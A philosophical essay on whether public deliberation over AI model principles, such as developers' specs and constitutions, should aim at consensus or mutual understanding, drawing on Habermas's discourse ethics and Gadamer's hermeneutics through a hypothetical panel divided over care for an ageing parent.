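# Consensus or Mutual Understanding: What Public Deliberation on AI Values Should Aim At

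## What public deliberation on AI values decides, and what it can aim at

In public deliberation on AI values, ordinary people discuss how AI systems should behave, usually to inform the written principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Participants give each other reasons and may change their views before anyone decides anything. Philosophers disagree about the purpose of such discussion. On the usual reading of discourse ethics, the theory of Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, participants should seek agreement. Hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation associated with Hans-Georg Gadamer, places more weight on participants understanding one another, whether or not they agree.

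### Why developers ask the public

Companies with widely used AI models write down how those models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has an 84-page constitution for its model Claude. Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" on 14 September 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Developers use these texts in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content directly shapes what the model does, though they add that training is difficult and the model will sometimes fall short.

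OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends the length of the Spec against the objection that a capable enough model could work out good conduct from a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It accepts this reasoning for mathematics, where anyone can check an answer, but not for ethics, where there is often "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". More intelligence does not determine which trade-off a model should make. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing definite to argue about, and the model would in effect settle the trade-offs itself.

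A model without such guidance is not neutral either. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with respondents to the World Values Survey in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any country surveyed. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI.

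Somebody has to write the guidance, and at present a small number of people do. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers on its constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor and one of the reviewers, pointed out at a Harvard panel that the company does not claim the document comes from the governed, as a political constitution is supposed to.

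OpenAI sought the public's views directly for *Collective alignment* (2025), recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read between five and twenty prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by the Model Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, deferred others, and set others aside. The public's role was therefore advisory, and the exercise was a survey by the definition above because participants did not discuss the questions with each other.

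### Proposals for public assemblies

Several writers in 2026 want more than a survey. Landemore proposes a three-tier process. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and, within months, draft a minimal statement of what people want AI to do and never to do. Participants from around the world would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people study a question together and make recommendations, would feed into a global citizens' assembly with the power to ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained its authority over decades.

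Landemore also proposes a global assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The assembly would be independent of both AI companies and national governments, and would deal with how fast AI development should go, not with the values of any model.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the lawyer Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a narrower plan for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years, after three months of briefing. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public, but would not write any themselves. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Frazier's council would have far more power over developers than Landemore's assembly, but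 less say over the wording of the constitutions.

Neither body exists yet, but smaller assemblies do. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in which 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals.

### A panel that disagrees about care for parents

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that his mother can no longer manage alone, and asks whether to move her into a care home. A panel of five people has to recommend how the assistant should respond. Four think it should set out the options and help the user choose freely. The fifth thinks caring for one's parents is a duty. In her view, an assistant that presents it as one preference among others has already misled the user. In a larger version of the case, 80 of the 100 panel members take the majority's view and 20 take hers.

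The majority's view is close to guidance that a developer has written. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview", and also to give weight to the interests of third parties, which would include the mother. The dissenting member could accept both instructions and still object, because she disputes whether a mother's care falls within her son's own purview. Askell and colleagues concede that their approach "is not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions", and this looks like an example.

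Personal settings would not resolve the problem, because they would favour the majority's view. OpenAI invests in personalisation partly because it expects that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone. Users who believe in a duty to parents could then have an assistant that speaks of duty, and everyone else could have one that does not. But such a duty, if there is one, also binds a son who has not chosen that setting. In Habermas's vocabulary, the dissenting member asserts a norm, which binds everyone, while the other four hear a value, which different people may rank differently.

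The panel could reach its recommendation in several ways. In a vote, the organisers count the positions as they stand, and the majority wins by four to one, or by 80 to 20. Nobody has to give a reason or listen to one. In bargaining, the dissenting member might accept the majority's wording if the others support her on a separate rule, such as one that forbids the assistant to recommend a particular care home for payment. Such a deal can leave every opinion unchanged, and its terms depend on what each side can offer or withhold. A lone member whose vote nobody needs has little to trade with, though 20 members out of 100 may have more if the organisers want a large majority. In deliberation, members can offer only reasons. The dissenting member may persuade someone that a parent has a claim on the child she raised, or be persuaded herself that the duty is to see that a parent is well cared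 for, which a good care home might fulfil.

Real consultations mix all of these. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules considered time on the waiting list and expected extra years of life, and critics questioned whether they were fair to the elderly and to the most urgent cases. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over the question through many rounds of public consultation, and it took 20 years to reach a formula, which weighed ten variables. The paper connects this slowness to what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma, the difficulty of having equal influence, mass participation and thoughtful discussion all at once. A mass vote gives up thoughtful discussion, while a small, carefully run assembly leaves almost everyone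 out. Much of the interest in deliberation software comes from the hope of easing this conflict.

### What the panel can aim at

The most demanding aim is agreement for shared reasons, which is consensus in the strict sense. The panel reaches it if the dissenting member convinces the other four that the duty exists, and all five then recommend that the assistant help users fulfil it. They also reach it if she comes to agree, for the majority's reasons, that the choice is the user's. This aim is usually attributed to Habermas, but *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe, who denies that Habermas wanted deliberation structured towards consensus.

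The panel might settle for agreement on a text, with each side keeping its own reasons. All five could endorse the sentence "The assistant should first ask what the mother wants." The majority likes it because a free choice should be an informed one, and the dissenting member likes it because honouring a parent begins with listening to her. Such an agreement is easier to reach and may be all a developer needs for the case at hand. But it doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the son replies that his mother's wishes are beside the point. The majority's reasons suggest that the assistant should move on, while the dissenter's suggest that it should not.

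They could also agree about their disagreement, which political theorists call meta-consensus. The five would accept that they are divided on whether care for parents is a duty or a preference, and that a reasonable person could hold either view. They might then recommend that the assistant tell the user about the division. The dissenting member would not have to give up her view, since she can regard the opposing one as reasonable and still think it wrong.

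Mutual understanding requires each side to be able to state what the other holds, and why, in a way that the other accepts. If one of the majority writes "She thinks family is very important", she will reject it, because the four think so too. She might accept "She thinks the son is not free to weigh his mother's care against his own convenience". She may also have misunderstood the majority, thinking them indifferent to old people when they are troubled by a company's product telling millions of users what their family duties are. A panel can fully achieve mutual understanding without producing a recommendation.

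These aims can conflict. A vague sentence such as "The assistant should respect the importance of family" would probably get five signatures without anyone having to find out what the others meant. Careful work on understanding could instead reveal a deeper conflict than anyone had noticed. In her plan, Landemore hopes for a text that most people in the world would find acceptable, but she also warns against "papering over real disagreement in pursuit of a tidy global consensus", for instance between Western concern for individual privacy and the emphasis on development and data sovereignty more common in Africa and India.

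OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus on the Model Spec once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. But its staff share an employer and a mission, so their experience is weak evidence that the same precision would help people from different moral traditions agree.

An aim is also different from a stopping rule, which determines when the talking ends and what happens if people still disagree. The aim guides what people ask each other and what they would count as success. The panel can try sincerely for agreement all afternoon and still take a vote at five o'clock. In the experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements on behalf of a group, the researchers decided in advance to stop after one round of opinions and one of critiques.

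Stopping rules influence the discussion that comes before the decision. If a simple majority will decide, the four already have the votes and can win without listening to the dissenting member. If the decision must be unanimous, she has a veto, and the others have a motive to wear her down. An observer therefore can't learn much from a final vote about whether the group aimed at agreement, and even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the group reached it.

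### Four ways to misrepresent a minority

If the panel's report states the dissenting member's position accurately and then recommends the majority's, she has been outvoted but not misrepresented. The report misrepresents her when it misleads readers about her, which can happen in four ways.

The report may leave her position out. "The assistant should set out the options and help users reach the decision that is right for them" does not show that anyone objected, and in the larger panel it omits the objections of 20 people. OpenAI did this to some extent in its survey, where it concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreements among participants for later research. But it was open about that choice and published the data, so others could look for the dissent.

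Including her view in the report may weaken her position. Suppose the report adds: "The assistant may also mention that some people feel an obligation to their parents." She claimed that the son has an obligation, not just that some people feel one. She also wanted the assistant to treat that obligation as central, but the report only permits the assistant to mention it.

The report may instead reword her position in the majority's terms: "For many users, looking after a parent is among their deepest preferences, and the assistant should give it great weight." This turns her duty into a preference, which she denied it was. Members of the majority may well miss the change because the sentence sounds generous to her. The wording is strong, and it may even give her most of the behaviour she wanted, at least for users who have the preference. The best check is to show her the wording and ask.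 OpenAI did not do this with its final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation "may not perfectly match" what participants intended. Its procedure had no step at which participants could have objected, though this does not prove that it reworded anyone's view in this way.

Finally, the organisers may count her as agreeing when she does not. Suppose the text reads "The assistant should explain what care at home would involve", and she endorses it because she thinks a son needs to know how to do his duty. The organisers then announce that all five members want the assistant to support free choice. The text is accurate, but they have drawn the wrong conclusion from her endorsement. This mistake is also easy to make in the larger panel. If 90 of the 100 endorse a statement, at least ten of the 20 dissenters must be among them. Those dissenters may have changed their minds, picked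 the least bad text on offer, or read the sentence in a sense the other 80 never intended. The organisers cannot tell which unless they ask them why they endorsed it.

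## Agreement as the aim: how discourse ethics argues for it

The best-known argument that people who dispute a moral norm should seek agreement for shared reasons comes from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who died in March 2026. *Jürgen Habermas saw deliberation as democracy's lifeblood* (Chatterjee, 2026) summarises his view as holding that an ethical norm has legitimate authority only if all the participants in a discussion rationally agree to it. Habermas never gave the theory a definitive statement. He presented it in a series of essays from 1983 onwards and revised its principles over time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. The argument starts from what people commit themselves to when they speak and ends with a test for moral norms.

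### What a speaker takes on

Suppose the dissenting member of the care-home panel tells the son, "Your mother can't manage alone, and you owe it to her to look after her yourself." On Habermas's account, she makes three validity claims at once: that what she says about the mother is true, that what she urges on the son is right, and that she is sincere. The son is free to accept her remark or to reject it on any of these grounds. He can reply that his mother manages perfectly well, that children have no such duty, or that the speaker doesn't mean what she says, since she put her own father in a home last year. By speaking seriously, she has implicitly guaranteed that she could support her remark with reasons.

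Critics have asked why Habermas counts exactly three claims. Susen (2023), in *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere?*, lists intelligibility as a fourth, and others have noted that a listener may object to the volume or style of a remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Habermas assumed the number without proving it. The number matters little for the argument about norms, because that argument depends only on the claim to rightness and the speaker's readiness to defend it.

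Habermas's word for what speakers are trying to achieve, *Verständigung*, can mean that people understand each other or that they come to an agreement, and he often means both. His theory of meaning connects the two. People understand a remark, he thought, when they know what would make it acceptable, including the kind of reasons the speaker could give for it. If the listener accepts those reasons, speaker and listener have reached *Einverständnis*, or agreement proper. Habermas could therefore call reaching understanding "the inherent telos of human speech", the goal of speaking as such. If that goal included agreement about norms, anyone who spoke would already be aiming at agreement, and nobody would need to choose between agreement and mutual understanding.

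But the son can understand what the dissenting member wants of him and still refuse. He need not know how she would justify the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Heath, makes this point and regards it as potentially damaging to Habermas. Habermas later distinguished a weak form of communication, in which people rely on each other's claims about facts, from a strong form, in which they also share binding norms. This distinction allows people to understand each other without agreeing about what anyone should do, although Habermas argued against Gadamer that understanding within a tradition can leave its injustices unexamined. The case for agreement has to rest on what people do when they argue, because speech alone does not support it.

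### The rules of argument

When the son says no and asks for a reason, the two of them move from ordinary conversation to what Habermas calls discourse, in which people give reasons to convince everyone involved to accept a disputed claim. The definition includes the aim of agreement because someone who offers a reason instead of a threat or a bribe wants the other person to accept the claim for that reason.

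Habermas thinks that anyone who argues in this way relies on certain rules, knowingly or not. In *Communicative Ethics*, taken from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, Habermas (1998) gives the four he considers most important. Participants must not exclude anyone who has something relevant to contribute, must give everyone an equal chance to speak, and must mean what they say. Their yes or no must depend only on the better reasons, free of outside pressure and inner compulsion. An earlier list, which he borrowed from Robert Alexy's theory of practical discourse, also entitles everyone to question or introduce any assertion and to express their attitudes, desires and needs.

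He finds these rules by looking for statements that undermine themselves. "It is raining but I don't believe it" is not a logical contradiction, since both halves could be true. Yet nobody can sincerely assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. Habermas calls this a performative self-contradiction. The chair of the care-home panel would commit a similar one by saying of the dissenting member, "We convinced her with the better argument, once we had made the penalty for disagreeing too high." Pressuring her into agreement is not convincing her.

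Apel believed that a minimal ethics follows from what people presuppose in communicating, so that a sceptic who argued against it would already have accepted it. Habermas uses the test more narrowly, to identify rules of argument, and he holds that these rules bind people only as participants in an argument. If the other four want to say that they reasoned with the dissenting member, they must let her speak. But the rules don't require them to treat her fairly after the meeting, or to treat people outside it fairly at all. Habermas needs this restriction to answer the charge that he argues in a circle, because if the rules of argument were already moral rules, he would have assumed the morality he set out to justify. The restriction also means that he needs a further step to get from argument to morality.

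### The discourse principle and the universalization principle

To motivate that step, Habermas imagines people whose shared way of life has broken down. They still have conflicts they regard as moral, and they do not want to resolve them by violence or mere compromise. They first try to agree on an idea of the good life but fail because their traditions are too different. All they share is the practice of arguing with each other, so they look there for a standard that favours nobody's tradition. A panel recruited from many countries to discuss AI would start in much the same position.

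Habermas states this standard in his discourse principle, which he labels (D). Norms can claim validity only if they "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse", that is, in an argument about what to do. He uses "acceptance" to mean agreement based on reasons that show the norm to be justified, unlike a contract, which each party accepts for its own advantage. If the dissenting member gave her support in exchange for a separate rule about paid recommendations, her signature would not count. Because (D) asks whether everyone concerned could accept a norm, a norm might be valid before anyone has discussed it, or invalid despite universal approval if people were misled.

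(D) leaves open how participants should argue for a norm, so people who all accept the same scripture might satisfy it by quoting that scripture to each other. The universalization principle, or (U), is a rule of argument for people who lack such common ground. They judge a norm by "the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance", meaning what would happen if everybody followed it. The norm is valid when all concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, those effects on "the interests and value-orientations of each individual".

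(U) thus adds the requirement that participants examine what the norm would do to each person. They must also look at the norm from each other's point of view, which in Habermas's account takes both empathy and a willingness to revise how they describe themselves and one another. Because they must accept the norm jointly, a reason that appeals to only one of them is not enough. The 1983 version of (U) mentioned only interests and also required that people prefer the norm's effects to those of the known alternatives. Habermas added values later. In 1992 he widened (D) to cover legal as well as moral norms, which left (U) as the specifically moral principle.

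Habermas accepts that on factual questions a majority can be right without full agreement, and everyone can be wrong. Whether the mother can climb her stairs does not depend on what the panel agrees, and a well-argued consensus about it is at best a good sign that the claim is true. He thinks moral norms differ because there is no moral order "out there" for them to match, so when people agree on a norm after proper argument, their agreement helps to make it valid. Someone who believes that moral facts exist independently of what anyone would accept has less reason to treat agreement as the aim. The dissenting member may well hold this view, if she thinks that God or nature imposed the duty.

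Suppose the panel applies (U) to the norm "Adult children must themselves care for a parent who can no longer manage alone". If everybody followed it, some old people would be better looked after, while others would live with children who resented them. Some children would have to give up their work. Others would have to nurse a parent who used to beat them, and it is hard to see how they could accept the norm. Everyone is more likely to accept a narrower norm: "Nobody may move a parent out of her home without asking her, if she can still express a view." Even a badly treated child could probably accept that, and so could the parents. The dissenting member would then get part of what she wanted, in the form of a duty that binds every son.

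"All concerned" would include the mother, the residents of care homes and a great many users, none of whom sit on the panel. No real discussion could include them all, so Habermas allows participants to argue on behalf of absent people by imagining how things look to them. This brings him closer to Immanuel Kant than he wanted to be. Kant had each person test alone whether a principle could become a law for everyone, and Habermas objected that nobody can reliably do this alone in a society of many traditions. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that two people who imagine the rest of humanity are not much better placed than one. They have a point about the absent majority, but discussion does help those who are present, because a dissenting member can interrupt when others misstate her view.

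### The step that does not follow

In 1983 Habermas proposed to derive (U) logically from the rules of argument and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. His argument is roughly that if everyone may speak sincerely, on equal terms and without pressure, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none of his critics accept this derivation, and none of his followers do either, with one possible exception. The care-home panel illustrates the gap in the derivation. The rules entitle the dissenting member to explain what matters to her and forbid the others to silence her, but it does not follow that her concerns must count for as much as theirs.

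Habermas gradually retreated to presenting (U) as a hypothesis that would best explain how people judge norms when they can no longer rely on a common tradition. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib suggested a simpler repair. She would drop (U) as redundant and openly add two moral premises, universal respect and "egalitarian reciprocity", to (D). She thereby gives up the hope of refuting a sceptic, but makes clear what the argument depends on.

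The failure matters especially for discussions across cultures. Habermas acknowledged the suspicion that (U) contains European prejudices, and he hoped to dispel it by deriving (U) from rules that people follow wherever they argue. Because the derivation fails, he loses that defence. He also drew on a theory of modernisation, in which societies learn to replace inherited norms with norms they can justify to everyone. The critical theorist Amy Allen objects that this theory makes European modernity look more advanced. Neither point shows that (U) is wrong. Anyone who believes that everyone deserves equal respect, as many people outside Europe do, already has good reason to adopt it. But Habermas cannot persuade someone who rejects (U) merely by pointing out that they are arguing.

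### Where strict agreement applies

Habermas requires the agreement of everyone concerned only for moral norms. He divides practical questions into three kinds, and the son's problem contains all of them. Pragmatic questions concern the means to a given end, such as which homes have a free place and whether he could afford a carer. Ethical questions concern what a good life is for a person or a community. The son might ask what sort of son he wants to be, or a congregation might ask what it means by honouring one's parents. Moral questions concern what is equally in everyone's interest. People who share a history may agree on an ethical question, but Habermas sees no reason to expect this of strangers. He also gives morality priority, so no value, however dear to a community, can outweigh a valid norm.

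Strict consensus therefore does not apply to much of what people call "AI values". Whether an assistant should sound warm or businesslike, or encourage ambition more than contentment, depends on ideas of a good life, which people may rank differently. An organiser who demanded universal agreement on such questions could not cite Habermas in support. A ban on helping a son cheat his mother out of her savings, by contrast, looks like a moral norm.

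Rules for an assistant are harder to classify than these examples suggest. If the majority is right, the rule "The assistant should treat care for parents as a personal choice" concerns a value. But it would also affect millions of users and their parents, so the panel can ask whether all of them could accept it, given their different values. Perhaps more of them could accept a rule that the assistant describe the competing views and leave the decision to the user. Habermas might well recommend this as the impartial solution. The dissenting member would still object that this rule treats what she considers a duty as optional.

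He could answer that her duty has to pass (U) like any other proposed norm, and that in its broad form it probably fails. That is a fair answer about what the panel should recommend, but it doesn't justify reporting her claim as a personal value, even if Habermas's scheme might seem to classify it that way, because she claimed a norm, which the panel found not everyone could accept.

A developer's written principles also resemble legislation more than moral law, because somebody drafts them by a deadline and can revise them the following year. Habermas has a separate principle for legislation, under which a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a lawmaking process that is itself governed by law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants in that process may use ethical and pragmatic reasons alongside moral ones, and may settle for fair compromises.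 By that standard, the panel could properly recommend a text that its members support for different reasons. The comparison fails in one respect, because the people who live with an AI company's principles do not elect whoever writes them.

### Disagreement and majority decisions

Habermas did not expect public discussion to end in consensus, even on political questions that have a moral side. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation of the Political Public* (2022), he calls consensus "in any case unattainable" as a goal for the public at large, and complains that people often misunderstand what he means by an orientation to agreement. He does not picture democracy as a "convivial university seminar", because people who care whether their convictions are correct will quarrel all the more fiercely about them. "To argue is to contradict", he writes, and participants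 can learn from each other only if they have the right to say no and are even encouraged to. He judges public deliberation by the quality of people's contributions.

A person can aim at agreement that she believes is out of reach, because what she claims is different from what she predicts. When the dissenting member says that the son has a duty, she claims that everyone ought to accept this, because that is what it means to assert a norm. She can keep making the claim while expecting to lose by four votes to one. If she gave up trying to convince the others and said only "that's how I see it", she would no longer be arguing for a norm. In this sense, her argument presupposes an orientation to agreement.

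Susen reads the text similarly and treats dissent as part of deliberation rather than an obstacle to it. The text also supports Volpe against the usual reading of Habermas. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández finds that the designers of the Habermas Machine overemphasise agreement. Still, Habermas's text is about democratic politics, and he does not withdraw (U) in it. For him, the validity of a moral norm still depends on what all concerned could accept, even if no parliament or electorate will ever agree unanimously.

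Since decisions cannot wait for unanimity, majorities take them. The outvoted minority submits only "for the time being" and can go on arguing for a different result. Habermas attaches four conditions to this arrangement. The minority needs a fair opportunity to have doubtful decisions revised. Its members must be able to see from time to time that arguments affect what governments do. Enough citizens must look beyond their own short-term interests when they vote. And for everyone to feel that they belong to the shared political culture, it must be sufficiently separate from the majority's culture. Habermas also requires agreement on the basic principles of the constitution, and says that without it minorities would have no reason to submit. This is in effect an agreement about how to disagree, so it has something in common with meta-consensus.

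The care-home panel's four-to-one vote could therefore be consistent with Habermas's ideas, provided the panel heard the dissenting member's reasons and gave her a way to reopen the question later. The same holds for a vote of 80 to 20. But the background agreement that makes defeat tolerable exists, if at all, among the citizens of a state. The participants OpenAI recruited in 19 countries shared no constitution and could not vote the company out. If a developer lets a majority of such people decide, it needs a substitute for that agreement, such as a public commitment to revisit the text and answer objections. Otherwise the minority has little reason to regard its defeat as temporary.

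### Objections to the argument

The American philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who translated some of Habermas's major works, attacked the division between norms and values. To apply (U), participants have to know how a norm would affect everyone's interests. But people interpret their interests in light of their values, and in a society of many traditions they do not share those values. The majority on the panel may think that the mother has an interest in safety and company, which a good care home would provide. The dissenting member may think that she has an interest in being looked after by the child she raised, which no home can provide. The two sides then disagree about whether the move harms the mother at all. They seem to need to agree about values before they can agree on a norm, a requirement Habermas had hoped to avoid.

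The later wording of (U) is part of his reply. Habermas includes value-orientations alongside interests so that the discussion does not marginalize the outlook of any person or group. He also expects participants to revise their interpretations as they listen. The majority might come to see that the mother would feel abandoned in even the best home, and the dissenting member might learn that some parents dread becoming a burden more than they dread moving. Participants can certainly revise their interpretations in this way, but when they don't, they have no agreed description of the consequences and cannot apply (U). Habermas can then only say that the norm has not been justified and that few norms ever will be. In his later work, he does limit the moral domain to a small number of very general norms, such as those that express human rights. This preserves the theory but makes it less useful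 to a panel with a specific question about care homes.

The philosopher Rainer Forst, one of the few who still defend the division, argues that nobody may impose a general rule on others for reasons they can reasonably reject. He thinks reasons drawn from one's own idea of the good life are usually of that kind. Under this principle, the dissenting member could not bind all sons to her ideal of family life. The majority would face the same objection if their preference for free choice is one ideal of life among others.

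McCarthy's objection succeeds against any attempt to sort questions into norms and values before the discussion starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, holding that he and other critics have shown the line between the two to be blurred throughout, and that Habermas acknowledged a remnant of the good at the core of the right. But people still mean different things by "this binds everyone" and "this is good for us", and the panel's members understand the difference, since they are arguing about it.

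The political theorist Iris Marion Young raised a different problem. She argued that the norms of deliberation favour the calm, general and well-ordered speech of people with education and social confidence. Listeners take others less seriously when they make their point through a story or with visible anger. Suppose the dissenting member describes the two years she spent nursing her father. The others find it moving and ask what principle she wants to propose. She says that family is important, which is weaker than what her story conveyed. Young also warned that when a group seeks the common good, people with less power come under pressure to leave their own experience aside, while the group treats the experience of the powerful as the general view.

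Habermas's rules answer part of this well. They entitle people to express their attitudes, desires and needs as well as their theories, and Habermas states that participants may also dispute what counts as a good argument. Discourse ethics would therefore allow the dissenting member to insist that her two years of nursing are evidence of what a parent needs. He also welcomed "wild", unregulated communication outside formal institutions. He conceded to the philosopher Nancy Fraser that a society contains many overlapping publics, and admitted that he had neglected those of ordinary working people.

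So Young has not shown that the theory excludes anyone's way of speaking. Her objection to the practice still holds, because an equal right to speak does not ensure that others listen with equal attention, and no rule of argument can enforce that. A facilitator can help by working with the speaker to state the claim in her story and then asking her whether the statement is right. The panel needs a step like this anyway, because it has to recommend something and a story alone does not settle what an assistant should do. Young's warning about the pressure to find common ground is more serious for Habermas, because it concerns the aim of agreement itself. Under (U), agreement has no value if people reach it by suppressing their own experience, but a group that is trying hard to agree may not notice that it has done this.

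Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks that agreement without exclusion is impossible in principle. In her view, a political "we" exists only by contrast with a "they", and what people call a rational consensus is a temporary settlement that reflects who had power at the time. She wants citizens to treat each other as adversaries with a right to fight for their views. She fears that the ideal of consensus hides the exclusion and makes those who still object look unreasonable.

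The later Habermas is closer to Mouffe on much of this than their reputations suggest. In his 2022 text, he describes political disputes as having a "fundamentally agonal character", meaning that they are contests, and he wants citizens to see political rivals as opponents and no longer as enemies. Mouffe expects adversaries to share an allegiance to liberty and equality, though they will fight over what these mean. The remaining dispute is over the agreement on constitutional principles that Habermas takes for granted, which excludes people who deny that others should have an equal say. He can reply that someone must draw this line if the rest are to argue as equals, and Mouffe draws a similar one herself. She can answer that drawing it is still an exercise of power, and nothing in his text refutes that.

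Mouffe's stronger claim, that every consensus excludes someone, is less convincing. If all five members of the panel endorse the sentence "The assistant should first ask what the mother wants", it is not obvious whom they have excluded. Mouffe could point to people who were never invited, such as the residents of care homes, or to proposals that the organisers kept off the agenda. Such exclusions are possible, but they have to be investigated case by case and do not follow from the nature of agreement. Defenders of Habermas sometimes add that she contradicts herself, because anyone who complains of exclusion must believe in inclusion. This reply misses her point, since she regards some exclusion as unavoidable and asks people to keep it visible and open to challenge. A majority decision with a recorded dissent meets that demand fairly well, unlike a text that organisers publish as what "the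 public" wants without saying who objected or was absent.

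## Mutual understanding as the aim: how hermeneutics argues for it

A recorded dissent helps the dissenting member only if the report's writers, most of whom disagree with her, state her view correctly. Hermeneutic philosophers have studied how people come to understand a view they do not share. Hayashi, in *Hermeneutics and the Possibility of Cross-Cultural Understanding*, points out that interpreters developed hermeneutic methods for texts handed down from the past, and that the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor went beyond this tradition by applying them to other cultures.

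Most later writers start from Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (1975), first published in German in 1960. Much of the book concerns literature, law and scripture, but Gadamer models all understanding on a conversation between two people, so his account applies fairly directly to a panel. He wanted to describe what happens when people understand something, and he denied that any method could guarantee understanding.

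### How a strange view comes to make sense

Everyone listens with expectations. After a few lines, a reader projects a meaning for the whole text, and she corrects it as she reads on. Gadamer calls such expectations *Vorurteile*. Translators usually write "prejudices", but "prejudgments" is closer to what he means. In German law, the word meant a provisional verdict, which could turn out right or wrong. Gadamer blames the Enlightenment for reducing it to its negative sense. He thinks people need prejudgments in order to understand. For example, someone with no expectations about parents or duties could not understand the remark "He owes it to her".

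People around the four majority members talk of owing things to their parents when they feel guilty or are proud of their upbringing, so the four assume, without noticing, that the dissenting member is also reporting a strong feeling about family. In Gadamer's view, people become aware of a prejudgment only when something provokes it. He describes readers who are "pulled up short" by a text because it makes no sense, or not the sense they expected. The four have the same experience when they write "She thinks family is very important" and she tells them that this is wrong.

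Her objection does not yet tell them what she means. Here Gadamer draws on the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who held that people understand a statement only when they know which question it answers. The four have been asking which arrangement would be best for the mother and bearable for the son. "He owes it to her" sounds like a crude vote against care homes if they take it as an answer to that question. But the dissenting member is answering the question of what a man owes to the woman who raised him.

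Gadamer adds that people understand a question only by asking it themselves. He makes an exception for dead questions, such as how to build a perpetual motion machine. A historian can explain why people once asked that question without treating the answer as open. If the four see filial duty the same way, as something people used to worry about, they have decided against the dissenting member before hearing her.

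A person's horizon is everything she can see from where she stands, and it moves when she moves. Gadamer therefore denies that people are shut inside separate horizons, or that one person can leave her own and enter another's. Anyone who puts herself in another person's place brings herself along. She can gain a wider view that takes in both the other person's assumptions and her own, which Gadamer calls a fusion of horizons.

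Gadamer wants interpreters to bring out the tension between the two outlooks and warns against covering it up, although the word "fusion" suggests that they blend. In a later note he adds that people are always in danger of "appropriating" the other person by absorbing her into their own way of thinking. The report that restated the dissenting member's duty as one of the user's "deepest preferences" is an example of this.

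A real fusion would let the four see an assumption of their own. They had thought that setting out the options was neutral, but once they have asked her question, they can see that a list of options already presents a mother's care as something to choose or decline. They may still want the assistant to offer the list, but they now know that they have to defend it. The dissenting member, who had taken talk of free choice for indifference, may learn in turn that one of the four had an aunt who spent her forties nursing her parents because nobody had asked whether she was willing.

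Writers on AI disagree about whether a language model can understand or interpret. In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) attributes understanding only to historically situated humans. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) hold that generative systems do interpret, though differently from people.

### Does Gadamer aim at agreement too?

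Gadamer links understanding to agreement, so his text does not support a contrast in which Habermas stands for agreement and Gadamer for understanding without it. In a passage on the history of hermeneutics, Gadamer writes that "Understanding is, primarily, agreement". His German word for agreement is *Einverständnis*, which Habermas also uses. Gadamer later states that everyone who tries to reach an understanding aims at agreement about the subject matter. His chapter on language also describes partners in conversation as trying to be "at one with each other on the subject".

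Gadamer reasons that people normally understand each other because they are concerned with the same thing. They ask how someone could have come to hold such an opinion only when this understanding has broken down, and he regards that question as a retreat. He compares it to an oral examination, or to certain conversations between doctors and patients. The examiner finds out what the candidate thinks but is not trying to agree with him about anything. Nothing the candidate says can count against the examiner's own standpoint, so it has become "safely unattainable".

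Suppose the four write, "She comes from a culture in which children look after their parents." Even if this is true and she accepts it, it changes the subject from the son's duty to her background, and a fact about her background cannot show the four that they are mistaken.

If mutual understanding means only that each side can state the other's view in terms the other accepts, a skilled examiner could achieve it without taking the view seriously. For Gadamer, listeners must also treat what they hear as something that might be true, and should try to make the speaker's arguments stronger than she made them.

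He still does not think understanding requires agreement. He says that listeners must take note of another person's opinion "without necessarily having to share it", and that people can come to understand a view they continue to reject. He expects each partner to keep his own arguments in mind while weighing the other's. If they cannot resolve their differences, he thinks the conversation may produce a compromise.

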